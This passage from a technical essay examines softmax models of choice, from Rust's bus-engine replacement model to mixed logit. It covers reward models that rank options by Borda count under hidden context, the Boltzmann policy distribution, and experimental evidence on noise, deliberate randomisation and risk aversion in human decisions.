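where Zurcher sees both shocks before he decides. A very low ε(keep) could mean that a component has just failed, and a high one that the driver reports a smooth ride. A very low ε(replace) could mean that every service bay is full or that no rebuilt engine is in stock.

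Rust needs three assumptions to make this workable. Additivity means that a shock simply adds to the reward of an action, so a full service bay costs the same whatever the mileage. The shocks also follow the Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, which gives softmax in a single choice. The third assumption, conditional independence, is what extends the result to a sequence of choices:

P(x′, ε′ given x, ε and the action) = P(ε′ given x′) × P(x′ given x and the action)

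Here x′ and ε′ are next month's mileage and shocks. Once we know next month's mileage, this month's shocks don't help predict next month's shocks. This month's shocks affect next month's mileage only through Zurcher's decision.

Without conditional independence, the value of waiting would depend on today's shocks, and Rust would have to solve the problem for every possible combination of mileage and shocks. With it, the future depends only on mileage and the action. With β set to 1, the values are

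Q(x, keep) = −c(x) + γ × the average of V(x′)

Q(x, replace) = −RC − c(0) + γ × the average of V(x′), with mileage restarting from zero

V(x) = log(exp(Q(x, keep)) + exp(Q(x, replace)))

and Zurcher's choice is a softmax over the two Q-values. These are the soft Bellman equations again, because Zurcher will see next month's shocks before he chooses.

The equations have no closed-form solution, so Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops, which he called the nested fixed-point algorithm. The inner loop takes a guess at the costs and solves for the values. The outer loop calculates how probable Zurcher's decisions are under the resulting softmax, adjusts the guess and repeats until the probability stops rising. Rust divided mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles, and each round took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

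### How large are the unseen factors?

Choices alone reveal costs only relative to the size of the shocks. But Rust also knew what an engine replacement cost: $7,513 for the 37 older buses and $9,499 for the newer ones. For the older buses, the estimated replacement cost (RC) was 10.08 units of reward, so one unit is worth about $746. At that rate, the monthly cost of running an older bus rises by $1.70 for every 5,000 miles on the engine. Rust puts the figure for the newer buses at $3.75, which explains why Zurcher replaced their engines sooner even though replacing them cost more.

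A Gumbel shock at β = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.28 units, which is about $960 a month for the older buses by the same conversion. The estimated probability of replacing an engine levels off at about 7% a month at very high mileage. A 7% probability implies that replacing the engine is typically worth about $1,900 less than keeping it, and that Zurcher replaces it only in the occasional month when unseen factors make up the difference.

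These sums are large compared with the roughly $100 that 300,000 miles add to an older bus's monthly costs, but a major component failure could easily produce costs that large. Rust had no records of breakdowns or monthly maintenance costs, so he could not check the shocks against real events. If Zurcher had instead been careless, and his mistakes had happened to follow softmax, Rust's data would have looked the same. Evidence from outside the model is modest but encouraging. When Rust showed Zurcher several estimated curves of replacement probability against mileage, Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8%, which came from the specifications Rust preferred.

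### Did Zurcher plan ahead?

Rust compared a forward-looking planner (γ = 0.9999), who cares about the future almost as much as the present, with a myopic one (γ = 0), who replaces an engine only if doing so pays off this month. The forward-looking model fitted better. The p-value (the probability of an improvement at least this large if Zurcher were myopic) was 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. Pooling all the buses gives a p-value of about 0.0004, but Rust's own tests show that the two groups have different costs and shouldn't share one set of estimates.

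Rust concluded that the data "clearly reject" myopia, which is too strong for p-values like these. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recoded the model independently and obtained almost identical predictions from the same parameters. But when he rebuilt the dataset from the raw files, ten monthly observations for the older buses fell into a different mileage category, and the p-value for those buses rose from 0.053 to 0.078. He did not re-estimate the model for the newer buses.

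The estimated costs are a better argument against myopia. The myopic model can explain paying $7,513 for a benefit lasting one month only if running costs on the older buses rise by about $70 per 5,000 miles instead of $1.70. An engine with 300,000 miles on it would then cost over $4,000 a month more to run than a new one. This argument depends on knowing roughly what running costs are, because the two models fit equally well if the cost function is flexible enough.

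### The shocks have to be fresh

Conditional independence is a reasonable assumption when the unseen factor is temporary, such as a full service bay that will probably be free next month, but a poor one when the factor lasts, such as a hairline crack in an engine block. If Zurcher knows about a crack that isn't in the records, the shock in May will resemble the shock in April. He also gains little by waiting for a better month, so the model overstates the value of waiting. If he sends the cracked bus out on shorter routes, the unseen factor changes the mileage too.

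Suppose the commuter from earlier takes the train on 27% of mornings. If a fresh shock each morning is responsible, they should take the train on all five mornings of a working week about once in 700 weeks. If instead the car is in the garage for 27% of weeks, they will do so in 27% of weeks. The overall share of train journeys is the same in both cases, so the lasting factor shows up only in the order of the choices.

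Rust used this idea to test his assumption. If shocks are fresh, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once mileage is known. It didn't detectably help for the older buses (p = 0.15), but it did for the newer ones (p = 0.004). Rust suspected lasting differences between individual buses, which is plausible because the newer group combined three makes. So some of the noise probably wasn't fresh, even in this favourable case.

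An analyst who can observe the lasting factor can add it to the state. If the data include whether the engine block is cracked, for example, the remaining unobserved factors may again be independent from one period to the next. If the factor is a person's taste, however, the data are unlikely to include it.

### Tastes that differ between people

Economists usually handle differences in taste with mixed logit. Every person has their own lasting values, plus a fresh Gumbel shock for each option on each occasion. Each individual is therefore a softmax chooser, and the population is a mixture of them:

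P(a) = the average, over people i, of [exp(β Qᵢ(a)) / the sum of exp(β Qᵢ(b)) over all available actions b]

The analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of tastes, often a normal bell curve, and estimates its mean and spread. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) call this version the workhorse of economic research on differing preferences.

Separating lasting tastes from fresh shocks changes the predictions a lot. Suppose half of all commuters value the car 4 points above any bus, the other half value any bus 4 points above the car, and β = 1. With one bus, half of all journeys are by car. If the company adds an identical bus in another colour, plain softmax fitted to the population predicts that the car's share will drop to 33%. Mixed logit predicts a drop to only 49%, because most drivers strongly prefer the car to any bus. Under mixed logit, past choices also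 help predict future ones. With one bus, someone who drove yesterday has a 96% chance of driving today, compared with 50% for the population as a whole.

An analyst usually needs several choices from each person to estimate a mixture of tastes well. With only one anonymous choice per person, a population of consistent people with opposite tastes can produce the same data as a population of identical people who choose by coin toss.

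Many developers of language models fit a single reward function to comparisons from many people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single softmax model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of different ones, so this reward model is misspecified however much data the developers collect. The fitting procedure still returns a reward function, which amounts to the result of a vote among those people.

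### A vote that nobody called

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering, what they were told to look for and their mood. They prove that a softmax model fitted to comparisons affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly chosen alternative.

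Suppose a travel app learns what to recommend by asking five commuters to compare two options at a time. Three rank the car first, then the train, then the bus. The other two rank the train first, then the bus, then the car. All five always answer according to their ranking, and the app doesn't record who answered.

| | Wins against car | Wins against train | Wins against bus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
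| Car | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Train | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bus | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The car wins both of its head-to-head votes, but the train has a higher average vote share because it beats the bus every time. Fitting the softmax model by maximum likelihood gives the train a reward of 0.31, the car 0 and the bus −1.24. The fitted model predicts that commuters will prefer the train to the car 58% of the time, but they actually prefer the car 60% of the time.

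Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, raising or lowering any option's reward slightly must not improve the likelihood. Working out the derivative shows that this happens when every option's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

Borda count of a = the average, over options b, of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

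The right-hand side increases with r(a), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate reward for every option, conditions that a neural network trained on a limited sample meets only approximately. The equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and others, who assumed that the softmax model was correct, in which case the Borda ranking agrees with the true one.

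When people differ, the ranking also depends on how often the app shows each option. In the example, the train comes first only if the bus makes up more than 20% of the options drawn for comparison. If the app shows the bus less often, the car comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The three commuters who like driving can also move the car to the top by pretending to prefer the bus to the train.

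*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the standard complaint about the Borda ranking, that it can pass over an option that would win every head-to-head vote, as it does here with the car. In its defence, everybody finds the train at least tolerable, while two of the five put the car last. Reasonable people can prefer either Borda or head-to-head voting, but a developer who treats the reward model as a measurement of what people want has chosen between them without noticing. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the softmax model as a social-choice assumption whenever the people providing the comparisons disagree.

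### Strong and weak preferences

A more serious problem is that votes don't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and slightly prefer other content, but the few who need the grant need it badly. Users would gain on average if the chatbot mentioned the grant, yet the fitted reward is lower for answers that mention it.

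A better algorithm can't repair this because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information. Between the car and the train, the train is better on average if the three drivers prefer the car by 1 point and the other two people prefer the train by 5. The car is better if the drivers prefer it by 5 points and the others prefer the train by 1. Both cases produce the same 60–40 split. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average ranking from such data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people whose answers are noisy, including softmax choosers. People with weaker preferences answer less consistently, but the noise doesn't help because anonymous data don't show who was consistent.

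Aouad and colleagues show how wrong the fitted reward can be. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 point from an option and 30% lose 10, and everyone is a softmax chooser with β = 1. The option wins about 51% of comparisons with doing nothing, so it gets a positive reward, even though people lose an average of 2.3 points from it. Increasing the loss from 10 to 1,000 points would make no visible difference, because the people who lose already reject the option practically every time. In the case they analyse mathematically, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's tastes, and those with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

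Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, despite unseen factors, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if each option's deviations from its average are independent of the other options' and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution. This condition closely resembles the assumption about Zurcher's shocks. Fresh moods that affect each option independently would satisfy it, but the commuters' tastes don't, because those who dislike driving like both the train and the bus.

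Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 on a public dataset for training chatbots. People had been instructed to pick the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, so the instruction was the hidden context. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

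Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that the comparisons conflict. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden context without access to the instructions. Judging responses by the bottom end of their distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%. The improvement came from this caution, since a model of the same type that judged responses by their average scores preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. Caution protects a minority who would suffer from a response, but it could also suppress a response that a minority badly needs.

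The problem affects more than one training method. Shirali and colleagues later proved that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first reduce repeated judgements of each pair to a majority verdict. Options are then ranked by how many head-to-head votes they win instead of by Borda, and the car would come first in the example.

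There are two main ways to deal with this problem, and each has a drawback. One is to record who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues derive a correction that needs only pairs of answers from the same person, because a second answer shows how far people differ. The correction improves the approximation, but some error remains. The other is to assume something about the distribution of tastes. Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric around the average, as in mixed logit with normally distributed tastes. The majority then always prefers the option with the higher average utility, so Aouad and colleagues fit rewards that agree with as many individual choices as possible. In a simulation with artificial personas modelled on real users, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But symmetry rules out the most concerning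 cases, such as the Pell Grant example, where a small group cares a great deal and no group of the same size cares as much in the opposite direction.

### A commuter who always takes the longer route

Lasting deviations cause prediction errors even with a single person whose goals the observer knows. In an example from *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a person walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Most people would expect them to take A again on the fifth day, but the softmax model still predicts B.

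Suppose B is one point better than A and two points better than C, and β = 3. Softmax gives B a probability of 95% and A just under 5%. The chance of four A's in a row is then about 5 in a million, so an observer who sees this ought to doubt the model. But the reward and β are fixed, so the model still gives B a probability of 95% on day five.

The same thing happens in any MDP. Under the maximum causal entropy model, which is also the trajectory model when outcomes are certain, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product with one factor for each action, π(a | s), and one for each change of state. To predict the next action, divide the probability of the history including that action by the probability of the history without it:

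P(aₜ given the whole history) = P(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) / P(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

Every factor from earlier steps appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so past actions matter only because they led to the present state. Softmax over optimal values has the same property. This property is the counterpart of Rust's conditional independence. If the shocks are drawn independently each period, yesterday's choice does not help predict today's, given the current state.

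If the observer doesn't know the reward, past actions affect the prediction only by changing the observer's beliefs about the reward. If the person has never noticed that B is shorter, the observer will mistake this habit for a preference, just as the earlier observer mistook a week without a car for a dislike of driving.

### Choosing a policy at random instead of an action

In the Boltzmann policy distribution, which Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed in 2022, the person's single draw of a policy favours better ones:

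p(π) proportional to exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward from following policy π. Every observed action is now evidence about which policy the person has, and the observer uses it to update each policy's probability by Bayes' rule. The observer then predicts the next action by averaging the predictions of all policies, weighted by their updated probabilities.

With two routes, a policy is one number q, the probability of taking the longer route A on any given day. Suppose all values of q would be equally likely if the routes were equally good, and that always taking A lowers βJ by 3 compared with always taking B. Each policy then has weight exp(−3q). Before seeing any choices, the observer gives A a probability of 28%. This rises to 48% after one day of A and 76% after four. An ordinary softmax model that started at 28% would stay there.

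How fast the observer learns depends on how the policies are weighted before rewards are taken into account. In their main experiments, Laidlaw and Dragan favour policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, so a few observations are enough. The model still treats habits that greatly reduce reward as unlikely, and they warn that it may fail for people who are far from optimal.

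A realistic problem has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. They then sample 50,000 policies, have each play a game, and train a second network on these games to predict the next action from everything that came before. They need to know the reward to do this, but they don't need data from people.

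They tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The games lasted about three minutes and used three kitchen layouts. Neither ordinary softmax nor a model of optimal play predicted the players' actions better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people playing. In state after state, players repeated the same inefficient move, and the new model learned to predict it while softmax kept predicting the efficient one.

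Part of the gap arises because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, and a model can score well by predicting that. This is why a version that ignored rewards altogether seemed to rival the best models. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, that version did badly and ordinary softmax improved, though it remained worse than the Boltzmann policy distribution. Softmax therefore does capture something about how people play, and it appears no better than chance only when the "stay" actions are included.

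Artificial partners for the game did consistently better when trained with simulated players from the Boltzmann policy distribution than with softmax players, though they were tested with a network that imitated people, not with actual people. Partners that could remember the other player's actions did no better than those that couldn't, which is surprising if learning a player's habits is the main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory were simply harder to train.

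The reward was known in all of these tests, so a persistent deviation could only be an error. Laidlaw and Dragan expected the model to improve reward inference too, but they left that for future work. The model would stop an observer from counting four days of route A as four separate pieces of evidence that the person prefers A. The observer would still have to decide whether the person has a lasting habit or a lasting taste, and both predict route A on the fifth day.

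## Is human choice itself random, and where does the randomness arise?

In Rust's model of Harold Zurcher, all the noise comes from the observer's ignorance. But people may also choose differently when nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Researchers can test this by giving the same person the same decision again.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose the commuter faces two identical mornings. If each choice is a fresh softmax draw with a 27% chance of the train, the two choices will differ with probability

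2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 39%

If the choice depends entirely on something the observer overlooked, such as rain, and the weather is the same both times, the two choices will never differ. If they differ between 0 and 39% of the time, that suggests a mixture.

People asked to make the same choice again may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, so researchers usually space the repeats out and don't tell participants about them. It is harder to control everything else that changes between repeats, such as mood or where the person happened to look first. These changes count as randomness even if they fully determined the choice. Repeated choices can therefore put an upper limit on how random people are, but they can't show that the brain itself is random.

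People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on choices between gambles, where the amounts and odds are displayed, so there is little to misperceive. When two gambles have similar expected values, people reverse their choice about 25% of the time when they see the pair again. Some of these reversals could reflect a gradual change in preference, since people drift towards safer gambles during an experiment. But an analysis that allowed for this drift still found that more than 14% of repeated choices were inconsistent. Choosing by coin toss would produce reversals 50% of the time, so people also have stable preferences between such gambles, which an observer who only calculates expected values would mistake for noise.

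Reversals are much rarer when one gamble is plainly better. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 beats a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two experiments with pairs like this, people were inconsistent only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. The expected values in the example are £1 apart. Softmax over expected value predicts the same reversal rate for any pair £1 apart, however hard the comparison is.

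### Errors in reasoning

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment to find out where the noise comes from. Participants saw rapid sequences of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, and judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured certain tilts, so each card was weak evidence and the best strategy was to add the evidence up. Participants could misperceive a card (sensory noise), misjudge or wrongly add up what the cards implied (inference noise), or reach the right conclusion but give a different answer (response noise).

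The variability grew roughly in proportion to the number of cards. Response noise would not produce this growth, because it enters once per decision and should be the same after 2 cards as after 16. Misperception could explain the growth only if participants had trouble telling apart tilts about 19 degrees apart. In a second experiment, a new group of participants also had to judge single cards, and their threshold was only 2.4 degrees. In a model with all three sources, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment's two-deck task, perception for 6% and the response for 5%. In the second experiment, the figures were 96%, 1% and 3%.

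As a literal description of the mind, softmax adds noise at the response stage, but noise at that stage hardly mattered in this task. Unlike response noise, inference errors accumulate across cards. The standard deviation of the total error doubles when the number of cards rises from 4 to 16, so a softmax over the total evidence would need about half the β. People still do better with more cards because the evidence grows faster than the error.

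Some of these errors could have been systematic, so a third experiment showed every sequence twice without telling participants. The consistency of their answers implied that about two-thirds of the suboptimality was unstructured and about a third was systematic. For instance, participants gave too much weight to the most recent cards and to tilts close to vertical or horizontal. An observer who assumed that they weighed the evidence correctly would estimate a β that reflected both these biases and the random errors.

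The cards appeared at about three per second, which is more time pressure than most people face when deciding how to get to work. But the result doesn't seem to depend on time pressure. Sanborn and colleagues report that a later study of visual search found a similar amount of inference noise when people could look for as long as they liked, and that sensory noise made up a larger share when their viewing time was limited.

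Sanborn and colleagues argue that the imprecision is a by-product of a sensible method. Exact probability calculations are too hard, so the mind may draw a few possibilities at random, each similar to the one before, and judge from those. The commuter might estimate the chance of an express by recalling a handful of mornings. This would explain why people's numerical estimates are occasionally far off and why successive errors resemble each other. Softmax cannot produce the second pattern because it treats each error as independent.

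### Errors that stay in memory

Errors last longer still when they get into what a person has learned. In standard models of learning from reward, people update their estimate of an option each time they try it. With noise in the update, the rule is roughly

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate) + error

where the error tends to be larger when the reward is more surprising. In a 2019 experiment by Findling and co-authors, people chose between options whose payoffs drifted over time. The model that fitted best had noise in the updates, and much of what a softmax-only model had treated as random choice or exploration turned out to be noise in learning.

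Suppose the commuter correctly values driving at 2, but an error in learning makes them value the train at 2.5 instead of 1, so they take the train. With a learning rate of 0.3 and no further errors, the next journey lowers the estimate to 2.05 and the one after that to 1.74, so they go back to driving. An observer who uses softmax with the true values would count the two train journeys as independent slips, although both follow from a single error. Underestimates can last even longer. If the commuter comes to believe driving is worth only 0.5, they stop driving and get no new experience to correct the belief.

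*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) tested whether learning noise and choice noise change together. Participants repeatedly chose between two options under three conditions. In the reference condition, each option had a fixed average reward. In another, individual rewards varied more, and in the volatile condition, the averages changed over time. The model combined noisy learning updates with a softmax choice rule, whose temperature is the inverse of β. Fitting the behaviour of the 154 participants required both kinds of noise.

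In the volatile condition, learning noise fell while choice temperature rose. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a second group of 142 people. This makes sense, because it helps to learn precisely and keep checking the other option when the world is changing. The two changes were unrelated across participants, so they don't look like effects of a single noise setting. People with a higher temperature switched between options much more often (a correlation of 0.71), whereas people with more learning noise switched slightly less often but were less accurate. A single β fitted to these choices would combine the fall in learning noise with the rise in choice temperature.

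Separating the two sources depends on the model, because no participant faced the same history twice. Lee and colleagues did check on simulated data that their method could tell the sources apart.

### Exploring on purpose

Trying an option that currently looks worse can be worthwhile if the person will have more chances to use what they learn. A newcomer to the city who takes the train once in their first week may want to find out what it is like. The trip can be an optimal action in an MDP whose state includes what the person knows, but it looks like noise if the analyst leaves that knowledge out.

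In an experiment called the Horizon Task, people play many short games with two slot machines. The instructions dictate the first four plays, and the person then makes either one or six free choices. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, describe two ways the first free choice differs when people have six rather than one. People more often pick the machine they know less about, which is a deliberate search for information. And when they know both machines equally well, their choice is less predictable, which psychologists call random exploration.

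To test whether this extra variability is random, Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, had 65 students play the same games twice, several minutes apart, without telling them that the games repeated. Each student played about 65 pairs of games. If people were reacting to some detail of the rewards that the model omitted, such as the order of high and low payouts, they should react the same way both times. Their choices differed between the two plays less often than they would if each choice were drawn independently, but more often than they would under a fixed rule. Using a model with both random and deterministic noise, Wang and Wilson estimated that 14% of the variability recurred when the game was repeated, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%.

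The other 86% is an upper limit on randomness because it also includes the effects of anything unrelated to the rewards on the screen, such as where people looked or what they remembered from earlier games. Tests on simulated data showed that the method underestimates the standard deviation of the recurring part by about a third. Correcting for this would raise the recurring part's share of the variability from 14% to roughly a quarter, but most of the variability in this task still did not recur.

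Both parts of the noise grew by about the same factor when people had six choices to make. Wang and Wilson point out that doubling all the noise has the same effect as halving the weight of reward. So people may explore by giving less weight to which machine has paid more so far, rather than by adding randomness.

Choices alone can't separate these possibilities. Feng and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold. If the person starts out neutral and the threshold is fixed, the result is exactly softmax, with

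β = 2 × threshold × signal strength / noise variance

where signal strength is how quickly evidence builds up for each point of difference in reward. Halving the threshold, halving the signal or doubling the noise variance would all halve β. A lower threshold also makes people respond faster in a characteristic way, so response times can help. Feng and colleagues found that most of the change came from a weaker signal relative to the noise, and only a little from a lower threshold.

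Neither study proves that the extra variability has a purpose. Random exploration can be an effective strategy, but Wang and Wilson acknowledge that the right choice is also harder to work out with six plays ahead than with one. People might just make more errors of the kind that Drugowitsch and colleagues measured. Deliberately searching for information is easier to interpret, because it favours a particular machine instead of making choices less predictable.

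### Changing one's answer deliberately

Unlike in the experiments described so far, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015; journal version 2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, told participants that they would face the same decision again. Participants first chose between two gambles at a time, with repeats of each pair scattered among other questions. Later, they answered the same question three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would. One randomly selected round determined their pay.

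When repeats of a question were scattered through the experiment, 90% of participants answered the same question differently at least once. When the repeats were announced, 71% still did. In some rounds, participants could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. Asked afterwards why they had changed their answers on announced repeats, 79% said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

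Someone who maximises expected reward gains nothing by flipping a coin between two options, because the flip is worth the average of their values, which is never more than the better of the two. Agranov and Ortoleva explain deliberate randomising with a model of a cautious person who considers several ways of valuing a gamble and goes by the most pessimistic. In a simplified example, gamble A is worth 60 under one valuation and 40 under another, while gamble B is worth 40 under the first and 60 under the second. Each gamble is worth 40 at worst, but a coin flip between them is worth 50 under both valuations, so the cautious person prefers the coin flip.

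No softmax can reproduce this preference in general. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva prove in *Deliberately Stochastic* that people who mix in this way must sometimes choose an option more often after another is added, which random utility models, including softmax, rule out. For example, if the cautious person can have A or a certain 45, they always take the 45. If B is added, they mix A and B equally, so the probability that they choose A rises from 0 to 50%.

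Cautious mixing also responds differently to incentives. If A improves by the same amount on both views, the best mixture remains half A and half B until the improvement exceeds 20 points, when the person switches to A altogether. A softmax fitted to the original 50–50 split with β = 0.1 would predict that a 10-point improvement raises A's share to 73%.

The pattern of switching also counts against softmax. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment with 49 students. On announced repeats, nobody switched between 98 tokens for certain and 103 for certain, a gap of 5. Almost all the switching involved harder comparisons, such as a gamble paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 with equal probability against one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94. Those gambles differ in expected value by 7.25, so softmax over expected value predicts less switching between them than between the two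 certain amounts. With β fixed, softmax also predicts less switching at higher stakes, but when Agranov and Ortoleva made the stakes ten times higher for one question, half of the participants still switched, much as before.

People may not actually want to randomise. Agranov and Ortoleva note that their results don't rule out a random utility model in which new shocks arise for each question, even when the person knows that the questions are identical. Softmax makes this assumption. They instead assume that the shocks stay the same when a question is repeated in a row, which fits the common view that shocks come from sources such as mood and information. They concede that their tests would not be decisive under other interpretations.

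Adamo and Coricelli also recorded mouse movements. On announced repeats, the path to the first answer curved towards the rejected option, but the paths to later answers were much straighter, as if participants were carrying out a plan. On scattered repeats, the paths were equally curved every time. People who switched on hard questions in one condition were no more likely to do so in the other, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva had found a strong correlation across their questions. With scattered repeats, 24% of participants switched when one option was plainly better, which looks more like error than hedging. Deliberate switching on announced repeats therefore doesn't show that ordinary switching, on scattered repeats, is deliberate too. The sample of 49 is too small to settle how closely the two kinds of switching are related.

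Other experiments support deliberate mixing but give no single reason for it. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found that neither difficulty nor mental load explained switching. People mixed more when prominent features of the gambles, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, favoured different options. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), participants could pay a small fee to choose an option themselves or let a computer choose for free, and a majority knowingly left some choices to the computer. This is weaker evidence than paying for a coin flip, because someone who can't decide has no reason to pay to choose.

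In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen raise a problem for the hedging explanation. They asked participants for twenty answers to the same question at once, in both games and individual decisions. Some people mixed their answers in every setting, so mixing seems to be a lasting trait. But many of them mixed even when one option was plainly better and hedging could only lose them money. Most models based on preference couldn't fit the results. Some people stopped mixing in these cases after the researchers intervened, which suggests that their mixing had been deliberate but mistaken. An observer who treats all intentional mixing as preference would be wrong about these people.

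### Is one β good enough?

Softmax may still be an adequate summary for predicting choices. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that different noise distributions can look almost the same when people choose between two options. The drift-diffusion model gives softmax exactly, whichever of its parts changes. The richer models also use softmax, since Lee and colleagues needed a softmax stage as well as learning noise. Most of the variability that Wang and Wilson measured did not recur, so independent draws are a reasonable first approximation for that task.

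These arguments are strongest when the prediction concerns the same people in the same circumstances. A transport planner who wants to know how many commuters will take the train next month can fit one β and ignore where the noise comes from. But the source matters if the planner wants to predict the effect of a fare cut. Commuters who have misjudged the train may not find out that it has improved until they try it again, those who are exploring may settle on it sooner, and those who alternate for variety may not change their behaviour at all.

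## Can the noise term absorb attitudes to risk?

The noise term cannot absorb a dislike of risk that makes someone prefer the option with the lower average. An MDP agent maximises expected reward. If reward is money, the agent values an even chance of 10 or 40 at its average, 25, and prefers it to a sure 20. Many people would take the 20. Softmax over expected money never gives the sure 20 a probability above one half, whatever β is. If someone takes the 20 four times out of five, the best-fitting β is 0, and the model predicts that they choose each option half the time, despite their clear preference.

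The usual solution is to model attitudes to risk explicitly and add noise. This has limits, because risk attitudes and noise can be hard to tell apart even when the model includes both.

### Risk aversion and CRRA utility

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists usually represent this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as money increases, so that losing 10 hurts more than gaining 10 helps. The person then maximises average utility instead of average money. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility:

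u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or log x when r = 1

The number r measures risk aversion. At r = 0, utility equals the amount of money, and the person is risk-neutral. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every amount by the same number never changes which option the person prefers.

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the gamble. For the even chance of 10 or 40, it is 25 at r = 0, 20 at r = 1, 16 at r = 2 and 13.7 at r = 3. Anyone with r above 1 therefore prefers the sure 20, and in money terms the preference gets stronger as r rises.

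### When more caution produces more gambling

If we add noise in the usual way, with a softmax over average utility and β = 100, the person takes the sure 20 in 50% of choices at r = 1 and 94% at r = 1.5. But the share falls to 78% at r = 2 and 54% at r = 3, so the most cautious of these people gambles almost half the time.

An observer who sees the sure option chosen 78% of the time can't tell whether r is 2 or about 1.06. If someone always takes the sure 20, the observer estimates r at about 1.34, where the predicted share of sure choices peaks at 95%, even if the person is far more cautious than that value implies.

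The cause is the scale of the utility function. When r is above 1, the utility of any amount greater than 1 approaches zero as r grows, so the gap between the two options eventually shrinks too. The gap is 0.027 at r = 1.5, 0.0125 at r = 2 and 0.0014 at r = 3. The noise stays the same size, so it eventually outweighs the gap. As with reward, β has no meaning apart from the units of utility, and here those units change with r, which the analyst wants to estimate. Merely entering the amounts in cents moves the peak from r = 1.34 to r = 1.13.

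Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that the problem is general. They call a model monotone if the probability of choosing the riskier option always falls as risk aversion rises. Random utility models that add independent, identically distributed shocks to CRRA utility are not monotone for any pair of gambles on which more and less risk-averse people disagree. The same failure occurs with normally distributed shocks and with the other standard utility function, constant absolute risk aversion. It can begin at ordinary levels of risk aversion. For a choice between an even chance of 4,500 or 50 and an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000, it begins at r = 0.49.

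### Randomness in the risk attitude

Apesteguia and Ballester's remedy is the random-parameter model, which moves the randomness from the utilities to r. On each occasion the person's r is their usual value plus a random shock, and they choose the best option for that r. In the example, they take the sure 20 whenever the r of the moment is above 1. If the shocks follow a logistic distribution,

P(sure 20) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(r − 1)))

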